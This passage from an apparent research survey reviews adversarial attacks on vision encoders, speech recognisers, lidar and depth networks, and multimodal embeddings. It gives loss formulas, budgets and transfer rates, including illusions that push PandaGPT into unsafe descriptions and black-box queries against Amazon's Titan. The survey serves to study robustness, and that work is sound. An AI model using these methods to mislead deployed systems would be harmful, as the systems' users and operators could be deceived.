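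Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked such encoders without using any head. If $f(x)$ stands for the encoder's features and $\mu$ for their average over a set of images, the attack minimises the cosine similarity between the features of the altered image $x$ and those of the original $x_0$:

$$L(x) = \cos\big(f(x) - \mu,\; f(x_0) - \mu\big)$$

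Subtracting the average matters because the features of some encoders all lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated images would look similar without this step. The attack minimised the loss with 50 steps of projected gradient descent and scaled the perturbation to a typical change of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

The most effective version of the attack cut the classification accuracy of the smaller of two DINOv2 encoders in the main comparison from 96.3% to 0.1%. On the same images, it reduced the score for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack designed only for segmentation lowered that score to 9.2 but left classification accuracy at 40.6%. Ordinary damage to the images had little effect. After strong JPEG compression, classification accuracy was still 95.8% and the segmentation score 81.2. Similar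 attacks also disrupted image search, captions and answers to questions about pictures.

Pulfer and colleagues mention depth estimation as a use of these encoders but did not measure it. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) did so in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*. The encoders they attacked are vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and use attention weights to determine how much information each patch takes from every other. The attack tries to move these weights away from their original pattern by minimising

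$$L_{\text{att}} = \sum_{h} \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{r,c} A_{h,r,c} \cdot A'_{h,r,c}$$

where $A$ and $A'$ are the attention weights for the original and the altered image, $h$ runs over the parallel attention units of the last layer, and $r$ and $c$ run over its $n$ patches. The product is large when both images produce high weights in the same places. A second term pushes the encoder's final features away from the original ones.

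The group tested depth estimation on photographs of indoor scenes and segmentation on another collection, both with a budget of 8/255. The table gives root mean squared error for depth (higher is worse) and overlap with the correct regions for segmentation (lower is worse). The last column, calculated from the others, gives the damage from the task-agnostic attack as a percentage of that from the specialised one.

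| Task and DINOv2 encoder | No attack | Attack designed for the task | Task-agnostic attack | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, small encoder | 0.49 | 2.60 | 1.46 | 46% |
| Depth, larger encoder | 0.46 | 2.74 | 1.34 | 39% |
| Segmentation, small encoder | 0.420 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 100% |
| Segmentation, larger encoder | 0.450 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 100% |

The task-agnostic attack roughly tripled the depth error without using the depth head or the correct depths, but an attack with access to both did more than twice as much damage. For segmentation, knowing the task gave no advantage. This difference is partly due to how the damage was measured. Segmentation overlap can't fall below zero, and both attacks brought it close to zero, while depth error can keep growing.

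Silva and colleagues argue that attention is a better target than the final features because depth depends on spatial relations between parts of the image. For the larger encoder, attacking attention alone raised the error to 1.35, compared with 1.07 for the features alone. For the smaller encoder, the errors were 1.50 and 1.44, which is much weaker support for the explanation.

The attack needs no information about the task, so one altered photograph should harm every head on the same encoder. However, the group measured depth and segmentation on different photographs. Pulfer and colleagues tested two tasks on the same set of images, which gives more direct evidence of damage across tasks, but neither task was depth.

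The damage depends on how much developers have changed the encoder. Pulfer and colleagues computed attacks on the public version of DINOv2 and applied them to versions trained further for classification. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% with the original encoder, 10.4% after a light adjustment that adds a few trainable values, and 92.4% after full retraining of the encoder. An attacker with only the public encoder would therefore have little success against a product whose developers had fully retrained it, at least in classification.

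Depth Anything, a family of depth models that many developers use, also starts from DINOv2 and trains the encoder further. If the classification result holds for depth, a perturbation computed on the public DINOv2 may do much less harm to Depth Anything. But Depth Anything's weights are public too, so an attacker can compute the gradient of its depth error directly.

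## Tests of transfer from one model to another

To test whether an attack works on a model that the attacker can't inspect, researchers use two models. They optimise a change $\delta$ on a surrogate $f$ until the attack works there, then give the altered input $x+\delta$ to a second model $g$ that played no part in the optimisation. If $y$ is the correct output and $t$ the attacker's target, the attack has transferred when

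$$g(x+\delta) \ne y \;\;\text{(untargeted)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad g(x+\delta) = t \;\;\text{(targeted)}$$

The targeted condition is far stricter for speech than for images, because an attack fails if one word differs from the target transcript. An untargeted attack needs only one wrong word to succeed. Recognisers also make mistakes on clean speech, so an untargeted result means little without the model's ordinary error rate.

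Between image classifiers, untargeted attacks transfer well, as the universal perturbation made on VGG-19 did. Targeted attacks, which force a chosen label, transfer less well. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) altered small images from CIFAR-10 so that ResNet18 classified them as a chosen one of the ten classes. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on ResNet18 and somewhat more than 30% on ResNet50. Papers on speech sometimes use a transfer rate near 100% as the standard for images, which is too high for targeted attacks like this one.

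### Speech recognisers with identical training

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *The Faults in our ASRs*, tested targeted transfer under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech with the same data and settings, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Each copy got about 8% of words wrong. They selected 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and attacked them with Carlini and Wagner's method, using eleven target phrases such as "open the door".

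The test produced 17,243 adversarial recordings, some with quiet perturbations and some with loud ones. None of them made another copy of the model output the target phrase. The phrase did not even appear among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts.

The group then repeated the test with copies that shared the random seed as well, and again nothing transferred. Training on graphics cards is not perfectly repeatable, because parallel operations can finish in a different order and round differently. According to the group, these tiny differences gave the copies different decision boundaries. The group also made 239,968 recordings with projected gradient descent, allowing each value to change by up to 5%, to check that the result was not specific to one attack, and none of these transferred.

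These large counts overstate the independent evidence, because many of the files are successive versions from the same optimisation. The first experiment had at most 98 × 11 = 1,078 different pairs of recording and phrase. Even so, no success in 1,078 independent trials would put the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

However, random differences in training cannot be the whole explanation, and some other factor must make them matter more in speech than in images. The ten image classifiers that Gupta and colleagues trained also differed in their random seeds, yet pixel perturbations transferred between them with little or no loss, although the perturbations were large.

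In a further experiment, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues replaced the arbitrary target command with the transcript that the surrogate considered second most likely, which usually differs only slightly from the correct one. Quiet perturbations transferred 6.5% of the time and loud ones 40%. With the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3.0% and 31%. Transfer therefore seems to depend on how far the target is from the original sentence and how strong the perturbation is.

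### Perturbations fitted too closely to one model

In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rejected the conclusion that optimised attacks on speech do not transfer. They suspected that the perturbations that failed to transfer were overfitted to peculiarities of the one model used to compute them. In their view, transfer depends more on the robustness of the perturbation than on the similarity of the models.

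One study started from a gradient attack, added random noise during the optimisation and restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. It used DeepSpeech 0.1.0 as the surrogate model and a two-second clip of a song as the carrier for each of ten everyday commands. Five of the commands transferred to Microsoft's speech service, and three of those also transferred to later versions of DeepSpeech. The other five produced only fragments, such as "to my home" for "navigate to my home".

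| Target phrase | Recordings that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also worked on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Also worked on Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

The group counted an attack as successful if the target phrase was among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or Microsoft's top five. That rule is generous, but it doesn't explain the disagreement with the earlier experiments, because the target phrase was missing from the top ten in those too.

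Loudness is a better candidate explanation. The signal-to-noise ratios ranged from about 4 to 12 dB, so the perturbation had between 6% and 41% of the music's energy. A perturbation that strong may contain traces of the spoken command that any good recogniser could pick up. The last row of the table also supports this, because an attack that exploited quirks of DeepSpeech should have worked on the next version of DeepSpeech before it worked on an unrelated commercial system.

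The timing of the words also fits this interpretation. The letters of "weather" followed one another at roughly the pace of synthesised speech in recordings made from one-second and two-second clips, but not in those made from four-second clips. The two-second clips gave the best results.

The two groups may both be right. A faint perturbation meant to produce an exact sentence failed to transfer between copies of DeepSpeech, but a loud one designed to survive added noise transferred to other systems for some of the phrases. Chen and colleagues also attacked Kaldi, using a stronger optimisation method from earlier work, and produced two commands that both Google's and Microsoft's services recognised.

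### Parts of the recogniser that hinder transfer

If a component of the recogniser prevents attacks from transferring, removing it should allow them to transfer. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) began by testing this on DeepSpeech in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. The transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they removed or changed.

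They moved to a much simpler recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, that takes one second of sound and outputs the spelling of a digit from one to nine. They trained five copies with identical settings, including the seed, and attacked each one. On average, 42% of the adversarial recordings made another copy output the target digit. They then changed one part at a time, retrained all five copies and repeated the attack.

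| Change to the simple recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of fixed frequency features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a sequence of letters | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

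A recurrent layer carries information from each frame of sound to the next, so an attack's failure in one frame can affect later ones. Removing this layer doubled the transfer rate. Making the network choose one label for the whole recording, as an image classifier does for an image, had an even larger effect, and nearly every attack transferred.

The second row helps check whether sound itself resists transfer. The same network was harder to attack through a surrogate with pictures as input than with sound. But the group had to flatten each picture into a row of 16,384 values and pass it through processing designed for sound, which separates neighbouring pixels, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary image classifiers.

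The attack was also unusually strong, because it penalised large perturbations without capping them and the group kept only recordings that the surrogate assigned to the target with more than 99% confidence. As in the experiment with Microsoft's service, some of these recordings may have sounded a little like the target. The differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves, but they don't fully explain the results for DeepSpeech, which the group considered too complex for any single change to make a difference.

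### How much the target specifies

The effects of vocabulary, sequence length and output format suggest another explanation. Olivier and colleagues argue that an attack becomes harder to transfer the more precisely it fixes the output. A targeted attack on CIFAR-10 selects one of ten classes. With a vocabulary of 170,000 English words, the number of possible five-word transcripts is

$$170{,}000^5 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{26}$$

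Choosing one of these five-word sequences takes about 87 bits of information, compared with 3.3 bits for one of ten classes. Most of the sequences are nonsense that a recogniser would hardly ever produce, so the effective number is smaller. But even if only 100 words were plausible at each position, there would be $100^5 = 10^{10}$ sentences to choose from.

The group tested the argument from both sides. First they made an image attack more specific. The attacker had to dictate the $k$ most likely classes in order, instead of only the most likely one. For $k = 3$ there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities. As $k$ grew, success on the surrogate stayed above 95%, but success on the other network fell from above 30% to about 10%, which is what guessing would achieve. The score was the share of positions with the right class, so it would have stayed constant if the chance of success at each position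 had. The fall is therefore not just a consequence of having to get more positions right at once.

Another experiment used a less specific speech attack, in which the attacker only had to add the word "But" to the beginning of the transcript. It used five small recognisers that differed only in their random seeds. The attack transferred from one recogniser to another 18% of the time on average, and between 11% and 28% of the time for individual pairs.

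A rough calculation connects that result to the zeros for DeepSpeech. If each word of a five-word command transferred independently with a probability of 18%, the whole command would transfer with a probability of $0.18^5$, or about once in 5,300 attempts. This figure is only an illustration, because the two experiments used different recognisers and words in a sentence aren't independent. But it shows that the transfer rate for complete phrases can be close to zero even if audio has no special protection against transferred attacks.

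But specificity is not the only thing that matters, because between some recognisers whole sentences do transfer.

### Recognisers with self-supervised pretraining

Models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn in two stages. During self-supervised pretraining, the network learns from large amounts of speech without transcripts, for instance by predicting parts of the sound hidden during training. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of recordings with transcripts.

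Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, found the first signs that these models behave differently. They ran untargeted and targeted attacks on the same pairs of models. Without an attack, the target models' error rates were between 3% and 6%. In the table, "encoder" means the part of a model that turns sound into vectors, and "decoder" means the part that writes the transcript from them piece by piece.

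| Surrogate and target | Untargeted attack: errors relative to the correct transcript (higher is stronger) | Targeted attack: errors relative to the attacker's sentence (lower is stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder to the same encoder with a decoder | 121% | 86% |
| Recurrent encoder to a transformer with a decoder | 34% | 108% |
| Transformer encoder to a recurrent model with a decoder | 14% | 96% |
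| wav2vec 2.0 base, from the version fine-tuned on 960 hours to the one on 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| The same pair in reverse | 84% | 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0, from base to large | 46% | 91% |
| wav2vec 2.0, from large to base | 37% | 63% |

Untargeted attacks did at least some damage to every target. Targeted attacks had notable success only between wav2vec 2.0 models, and even that was partial. The two models in the first row share an encoder, but the attack seldom produced the attacker's words on the model with the decoder, though it ruined that model's transcript. The two base versions of wav2vec 2.0 started from the same pretrained weights, which could explain their similarity. The large version started from different weights, yet some of its attacks still carried over to the base version.

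Olivier and colleagues then built an attack to transfer between models. They optimised each perturbation on two surrogates at once, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, for 10,000 steps, and used a third model, Data2Vec, to decide which version to keep. They left on dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, so that the perturbation couldn't depend on any particular part. The perturbations had a thousandth of the speech's energy (30 dB lower). The 85 recordings lasted three to seven seconds, and the targets were complete sentences from other recordings.

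The result was tested on twelve unseen models. Targeted success was measured as one minus the word error rate relative to the target sentence, so a score of 80% means that about a fifth of the words were wrong, not that 80% of recordings produced the exact sentence.

| Unseen models | Targeted success, by words | Word errors relative to the correct transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Six models pretrained on the same kind of audiobook recordings as the surrogates | 50% to 81% | 100% |
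| WavLM, pretrained on audiobooks and other speech | 22% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0, pretrained on Common Voice, a different collection | 20% | 100% |
| Four models without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

The attack made the transcripts of the first eight models entirely wrong and badly degraded those of the other four, so it transferred to all twelve as an untargeted attack. Its success as a targeted attack varied sharply with how the models were trained.

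The gap between the pretrained models and the others remained when the perturbation was stronger. At 22 dB, with roughly six times the energy, targeted success rose by a median of 10 percentage points on the pretrained models and fell to between 1% and 4% on the others. The language models that some recognisers use to correct their transcripts raised targeted success by 8 to 17 percentage points, because the targets were proper English sentences, which a language model tends to restore. But they did not cause the gap, since targeted success on the first six models was still between 40% and 64% without them.

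### What pretraining contributes

The unseen models differed in more than pretraining, so the group ran a controlled comparison using only wav2vec 2.0. They compared two versions trained from scratch with pretrained ones. Because this attack was weaker, with one surrogate and 1,000 steps, they measured success by the share of matching characters, which is already 15% to 20% for two unrelated sentences.

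Attack success ranged from 25% to 47% between separately pretrained models fine-tuned on 960 hours of speech. It was 7% to 11% from pretrained surrogates to targets without pretraining, and 2% to 4% in the reverse direction. Success between the two models trained from scratch was 19% in one direction and 23% in the other.

The models trained from scratch were also inaccurate, getting 9% to 11% of words wrong on clean speech, which might have caused the difference. To check, the group added a pretrained model that had been fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech and made about as many mistakes. Attacks from the large pretrained models still reached 43% on it, so pretraining seems to matter for targets, rather than accuracy. The evidence is weaker for surrogates, because the model with ten hours of fine-tuning was also a bad surrogate, and its attacks reached only 6% to 13% on the large pretrained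 models.

The same experiments support part of the argument about overfitting. With dropout off, the attack succeeded faster on the surrogate but lost its effect on other models. It still failed on models without pretraining when dropout was on. The number of surrogates and steps also mattered. With HuBERT as the only surrogate and 1,000 steps, the attack reached 19% to 55% of the target words on four of the unseen models. The full attack reached 41% to 64% on the same four without language models, although the recordings also differed. Transferring whole sentences at this volume appears to require both robust perturbations and similar models.

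Olivier and colleagues explain the role of pretraining using the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in images. A recogniser can transcribe speech using only some of the patterns in the sound, because high and low frequencies carry much of the same information. Two networks trained only to transcribe may therefore rely on different patterns. A network that has to predict the sound itself needs as many patterns as possible, so two such networks should share more of them. An attack on a long sentence depends on many patterns, so it would need a large overlap to transfer.

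This is plausible, but the group did not measure the overlap. The drop to about 20% for models pretrained on other recordings suggests that shared data contributes, not only the shared training method.

Transfer is a practical concern because many products may start from one public model. Olivier and Raj computed untargeted perturbations on the public pretrained wav2vec 2.0 base model, before any fine-tuning, by pushing its internal vectors away from their original values. At 20 dB, the two recognisers fine-tuned from that model got 82% and 96% of words wrong, compared with 10% for the large wav2vec 2.0 model and 8% to 23% for the other recognisers. Fine-tuning thus left the inherited weakness largely in place in these speech models. Pulfer and colleagues found that fully retraining the DINOv2 vision encoder removed most of the inherited weakness, so how much remains probably depends on how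 far training moves the weights.

### From wav2vec 2.0 to Whisper

In the newest of these tests, from June 2026, Xie and colleagues tested their untargeted attack on live speech. They trained the network that generates the attack's three-second perturbations against one recogniser, then tested the altered recordings on others. They repeated this for twelve combinations of how much speech the attacker had heard and how long the attack was delayed.

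Attacks made on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's average word error rate from about 2% to 11.3%, and to 19% in the best case for the attacker. Attacks made on HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's average to 8.4%. These rates cover the whole recording, most of which was unaltered. Within the three altered seconds, the median error rate was 56% in the best case for the attacker. A single universal perturbation made on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's error rate to 8.5%, so most of the transfer didn't require tailoring the attack to the speaker's words.

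The effect almost vanished on Whisper-small. Its error rate on clean speech was about 4%, and four versions of the attack, including the universal perturbation and one trained against HuBERT, raised it by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on average. The median error rate within the altered seconds was zero in every combination.

The group sees a boundary between two families of recognisers. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw waveform and assign letters to frames using the CTC loss. Whisper takes a spectrogram, and its decoder can use the surrounding words to guess a distorted one. Whisper also processes up to 30 seconds of sound at once, including the clean speech on both sides of the perturbation.

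All of these differences could help, but the experiment changed them together, and Whisper is the only model beyond the proposed boundary. Whisper also learned from transcribed recordings instead of through self-supervised pretraining. Older results contradict a general boundary. In tests by Olivier and Raj, an untargeted attack on a CTC recogniser raised the error rate of a separately trained model with a decoder from 4% to 34%. In tests by Olivier and colleagues, Speech2Text, which also has a decoder, got 63% of words wrong under attacks made on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, with a perturbation only a tenth as strong as the one used on Whisper. Those attacks covered the whole recording and took thousands of steps per recording. A stronger attack of that kind might also work on Whisper.

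*Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) still describes most adversarial recordings as specific to the model they were made on.

For audio-language models, the open question is whether the encoder attack of Ziv and colleagues would work on a second model with the same encoder. Success can't be assumed, because when a different attack was tested on the shared-encoder pair in the table above, the damage carried over but the chosen sentence was mostly lost. However, that attack targeted the surrogate's final transcript, while the attack of Ziv and colleagues targets the encoder's vectors, which would be the same in a second model with an unchanged encoder.

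### Lidar detectors and depth networks

In the closest test for lidar, by You and colleagues, wedges chosen using PointPillars also hid nearly all the targeted cars from SECOND. But the attack disturbed more than half of the wedges around each car, and changes that large may cause even two very different detectors to miss it. The high rate is good evidence that an attacker with strong spoofing equipment doesn't need the target's weights, though it does little to show that lidar detectors share image classifiers' sensitivity to tiny, carefully chosen changes.

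To test for that, researchers would have to shift points along their beams by a few centimetres, optimise the shifts on one detector, and count how many more objects a second detector misses than under random shifts of the same size. You and colleagues did not run that test, and Cao and colleagues could not have run it with their design because they attacked only Apollo's model. So neither study provides a transfer rate to compare with those for speech.

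There is more evidence of transfer between stereo networks. Wong and colleagues report that their perturbations also affect networks with a different architecture and a different training loss. This result is untargeted, meaning that any large error in the depth map counts as a success. All stereo networks have to match the left image to the right one, so a perturbation that disrupts the matching in one network is likely to disrupt it in another.

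For networks that estimate depth from a single image, the closest result to a transfer test is the task-agnostic attack by Silva and colleagues, but it used the target's own encoder. They did not try an attack prepared on one encoder against a depth network with a different encoder, which would be a true surrogate test.

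## Tests on foundation models that take in several modalities

Foundation models that accept several modalities give attackers a means of attack that models with one kind of input don't. If a model maps images, sounds and text into one internal space, an altered photograph might change the text a system writes, the recordings it finds or the pictures it generates.

### How one space holds several kinds of input

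ImageBind, a public multimodal encoder, has a separate neural network for each modality. The usual way to bring the vectors of matching inputs close together is contrastive training. For a batch of $N$ matching pairs $(x_i, t_i)$, such as images and captions, it minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big[\log \sum_{j} \exp\big(s_{ij}/\tau\big) \;-\; s_{ii}/\tau\Big], \qquad s_{ij} = \cos\big(f(x_i),\, g(t_j)\big)$$

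Here $f$ and $g$ are the two networks, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. The loss falls as each image becomes more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

ImageBind was trained only on pairs that included an image, so no pair joined a recording to a text. Its embeddings of barking and the word "dog" still end up near each other because both lie near its embeddings of dog pictures. Zhang, Jha and colleagues call this emergent alignment in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023). Of two related encoders, LanguageBind aligns every modality with a text encoder that stays fixed during training, and UniBind aligns them with reference points that a language model helps to generate.

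Such an encoder can classify inputs without further training. The user describes each class $k$ in words, converts the description to a vector $c_k$, and chooses the class closest to the input:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_k \; \cos\big(\phi_m(x),\, c_k\big)$$

where $\phi_m$ is the network for modality $m$. This is zero-shot classification. The same vector can also go to an image generator or a language model.

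Matching inputs from different modalities have surprisingly low similarity. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity was only 0.29 between photographs and their correct labels, and 0.11 between recordings and their labels. Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, found a similarity of 0.67 between a photograph of a tiger and a computer-generated picture of one, but 0.29 between the photograph and the words "A huge tiger". Images and texts occupy separate regions of the common space, and researchers call the distance between them the modality gap. An attacker can exploit this gap because an altered image can come much closer to a text than any genuine photograph does.

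### One attack suite on three encoders

Liao and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, to test how easily an attacker can push inputs away from their correct class. Three of the attacks follow gradients, and the fourth tries random changes and observes only the model's outputs. They attacked 2,000 inputs from each benchmark that has 1,000 classes, and 1,000 inputs from each of the other benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent without an attack and at a budget of 2/255, followed by the relative drop calculated from the two.

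| Input and benchmark | UniBind | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ImageNet | 82.9 → 4.0 (−95%) | 73.1 → 3.0 (−96%) | 75.4 → 7.0 (−91%) |
| Images, Places365 | 38.6 → 0.6 (−98%) | 39.2 → 1.2 (−97%) | 42.2 → 1.4 (−97%) |
| Video, MSR-VTT | 34.7 → 17.0 (−51%) | – | 43.6 → 0.6 (−99%) |
| Video, UCF-101 | 74.3 → 20.3 (−73%) | – | 71.5 → 0.4 (−99%) |
| Event camera, N-ImageNet | 12.7 → 6.2 (−51%) | – | – |
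| Point clouds, ModelNet40 | 71.8 → 0.0 (−100%) | – | – |
| Thermal images, LLVIP | 72.9 → 8.9 (−88%) | 80.0 → 17.5 (−78%) | 80.3 → 21.3 (−73%) |
| Sound, ESC-50 | 70.6 → 7.7 (−89%) | 57.1 → 6.9 (−88%) | 94.7 → 10.9 (−88%) |

(An event camera reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures.)

The claim that non-visual inputs are especially vulnerable holds for the point clouds but not for sound. In all three encoders, accuracy fell by a smaller share on sound than on either image benchmark, including at a perturbation size of 8/255. Accuracy also fell by a smaller share on thermal images than on ordinary ones. The paper's text gives UniBind's drop on thermal images as 78.13%, but that figure matches ImageBind's results. UniBind's drop was 87.8%.

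Robustness depended as much on the encoder as on the modality. With perturbations of 2/255, LanguageBind lost almost all its accuracy on video, while UniBind kept nearly half of it on one video benchmark and about a quarter on the other. The ranking of modalities did not hold across encoders, so it can't be treated as general.

Some of the apparent robustness may also come from weak attacks. The thermal benchmark has only two classes, person and background, so Liao and colleagues left out the two attacks that aim at a particular wrong class. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 then lowered ImageBind's accuracy only from 17.5% to 15.4%. Zhang, Jha and colleagues ran a 7,500-step attack on the same encoder with 100 thermal images from the same collection, and changed the label of every image at 8/255. The 15.4% accuracy left in Liao and colleagues' test therefore probably reflects the limits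 of the attack. UniBind's accuracy on MSR-VTT also levelled off, with 17.0%, 15.5% and 13.7% at the three budgets.

For point clouds, the concern is instead that the budget might have been too large. ModelNet40 consists of computer-designed objects, each alone in its point cloud. If the experimenters scaled every object to a radius of 1, shifts of 2/255 would hardly change its shape, and the complete collapse would reflect a real weakness. A row for random shifts of the same size would settle the matter, but the table doesn't have one.

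### Moving an input towards a chosen target

Zhang, Jha and colleagues wanted to decide where the altered input ends up. Their attacker takes an image or sound $x$ and chooses a target $y_t$ from another modality, usually a text. The attack then looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes the two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; 1 - \cos\Big(\theta^{(m)}(x+\delta),\; \theta^{(\bar m)}(y_t)\Big)$$

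where $\theta^{(m)}$ and $\theta^{(\bar m)}$ are the encoder's networks for the two modalities. The loss ignores the lengths of the vectors, because ImageBind scales them differently for different modalities. The group solved the problem with ordinary projected gradient descent and called the results adversarial illusions.

In each test, they matched 100 inputs with random targets. The table shows how often zero-shot classification then returned the attacker's label.

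| Altered input | Budget | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 1/255 | 93% | 90% |
| Colour image | 4/255 | 100% | 100% |
| Thermal image | 1/255 | 39% | – |
| Thermal image | 4/255 | 87% | – |
| Thermal image | 8/255 | 100% | – |
| Sound | 0.005 | 13% | 93% |
| Sound | 0.01 | 67% | 98% |
| Sound | 0.05 | 100% | 99% |

The sound budget limits changes to a spectrogram in ImageBind, but to the waveform in AudioCLIP, a second encoder for images, sound and text. The smallest budgets for images and sound are almost the same number, since 1/255 is about 0.004. At those budgets, sound looks far more robust than images in ImageBind and about as fragile as images in AudioCLIP. The ImageBind results concern altered spectrograms, some of which may not correspond to any sound that a loudspeaker could play.

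ImageBind gave 32% of thermal images the wrong label even without an attack, so the 39% at 1/255 is hardly an effect. At that budget, the attack raised the average similarity to the target from 0.089 to 0.574 for colour images, but only from 0.053 to 0.068 for thermal ones. Zhang, Jha and colleagues point out that a thermal image has one value per pixel instead of three, which leaves the attacker fewer values to change. By the linearity argument, this should make the effect three times smaller, but the measured rise was about 33 times smaller, so the number of values can't be the main reason. Zhang, Jha and colleagues also conjecture that thermal images are less susceptible because they start out less similar to the target texts.

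When the attack worked, it made inputs more similar to the target text than genuine examples are to their correct labels. With changes limited to 16/255, altered images had an average similarity of 0.96 to the target text, compared with 0.29 between photographs and their correct labels. For sound, with changes limited to 0.05, the averages were 0.78 and 0.11.

### How the error reaches other modalities

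A system built on such an encoder has two stages:

$$e = \theta(x), \qquad \text{output} = \phi(e)$$

The second stage, $\phi$, receives only the vector $e$. If an altered photograph has nearly the same vector as a sentence, $\phi$ should respond to it much as it would to the sentence. The attacker needs no access to $\phi$ and doesn't have to know which task it performs. If $\phi$ were an application that describes photographs aloud for blind users, for example, an attacker could choose a text as the target even though the application accepts no text.

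Zhang, Jha and colleagues gave images altered at 16/255 to BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from ImageBind's vectors, and ran an ordinary image classifier on the results. The attacker's label was the classifier's first guess for 64% of the generated pictures and among its first five for 92%. When the pictures were generated from unaltered images, the correct label was the first guess for only 42% and among the first five for 64%. When run directly on the altered images, the same classifier still recognised the original object in 77% of them, compared with 85% before the attack. The perturbation had little effect on the classifier because it doesn't use ImageBind's vectors.

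For text, the group used PandaGPT, which connects ImageBind to a language model. They altered thermal images to align them with the sentence "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT what the images showed. GPT-4o judged that 68% of the answers described something unsafe, compared with none for the original images. However, the experiment sent the thermal images through ImageBind's network for colour images, because PandaGPT handles thermal vectors poorly. In a single example with sound, an altered recording of a barking dog made the picture generator and the language model respond as if it were a classical concert. The success rates for sound come from classification and caption search. In caption search, the attack put the chosen caption first for 99% of recordings at a budget of 0.05.

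A generator is harder to mislead than a classifier, which picks the attacker's label whenever that label is closer to the input than the others are. In a test where the attacker could only query ImageBind, an average similarity of 0.26 was enough to force the chosen label 98% of the time. When pictures were generated from these inputs, a classifier's first guess was never the chosen object. With more queries, the similarity rose to 0.37, and the first guess was the chosen object for 38% of the pictures.

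### Which encoders share the weakness

The group also prepared illusions on one encoder, the surrogate, and tested them on another, with image perturbations of up to 16/255. The surrogates included two versions of OpenCLIP, an open family of image-text encoders. One uses a vision transformer (ViT) and the other uses a ResNet-50, an older network design.

| Surrogate | ImageBind | OpenCLIP-ViT | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP-ResNet |
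|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP-ResNet | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP versions | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Attacks transfer more readily between models that share an origin. ImageBind's developers started from a ViT version of CLIP, the original image-text encoder, and mapped the other modalities into its space. AudioCLIP started from a ResNet-50 version, and further training changed that space. Illusions failed on the finished AudioCLIP model and worked only on a partly trained checkpoint, which probably lies closer to the original CLIP.

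The high figures in the last row are limited evidence of transfer, because two of the four targets are the surrogates themselves and each of the others is closely related to one surrogate. The joint attack reached 90% on AudioCLIP, where OpenCLIP-ResNet alone had already reached 88%. The result shows that one perturbation can mislead two unrelated encoders if the attacker optimises it for both families, but not that it would also work on a third, unrelated encoder.

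The zeros mean that the encoders in this test must respond differently to the altered pixels, whatever they have in common on normal photographs. If the two spaces differed only by a rotation, as in Gupta and colleagues' theorem, and that rotation applied to images and texts alike, every similarity between an image and a text would stay the same and every illusion would carry over.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues attacked Titan, a commercial encoder whose design Amazon keeps secret. They used random search, which needs only the vectors the service returns, and favored changes that moved the image closer to the target and away from other labels. This succeeded for 30% of the images. Starting the search from illusions prepared on public encoders raised the rate to 42%, although only 3% of those illusions worked on Titan without queries. The paper reports a sample of 50 for Titan, so the improvement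 would be about six images. Each image took around 18,000 to 21,000 queries, which cost little more than a dollar.

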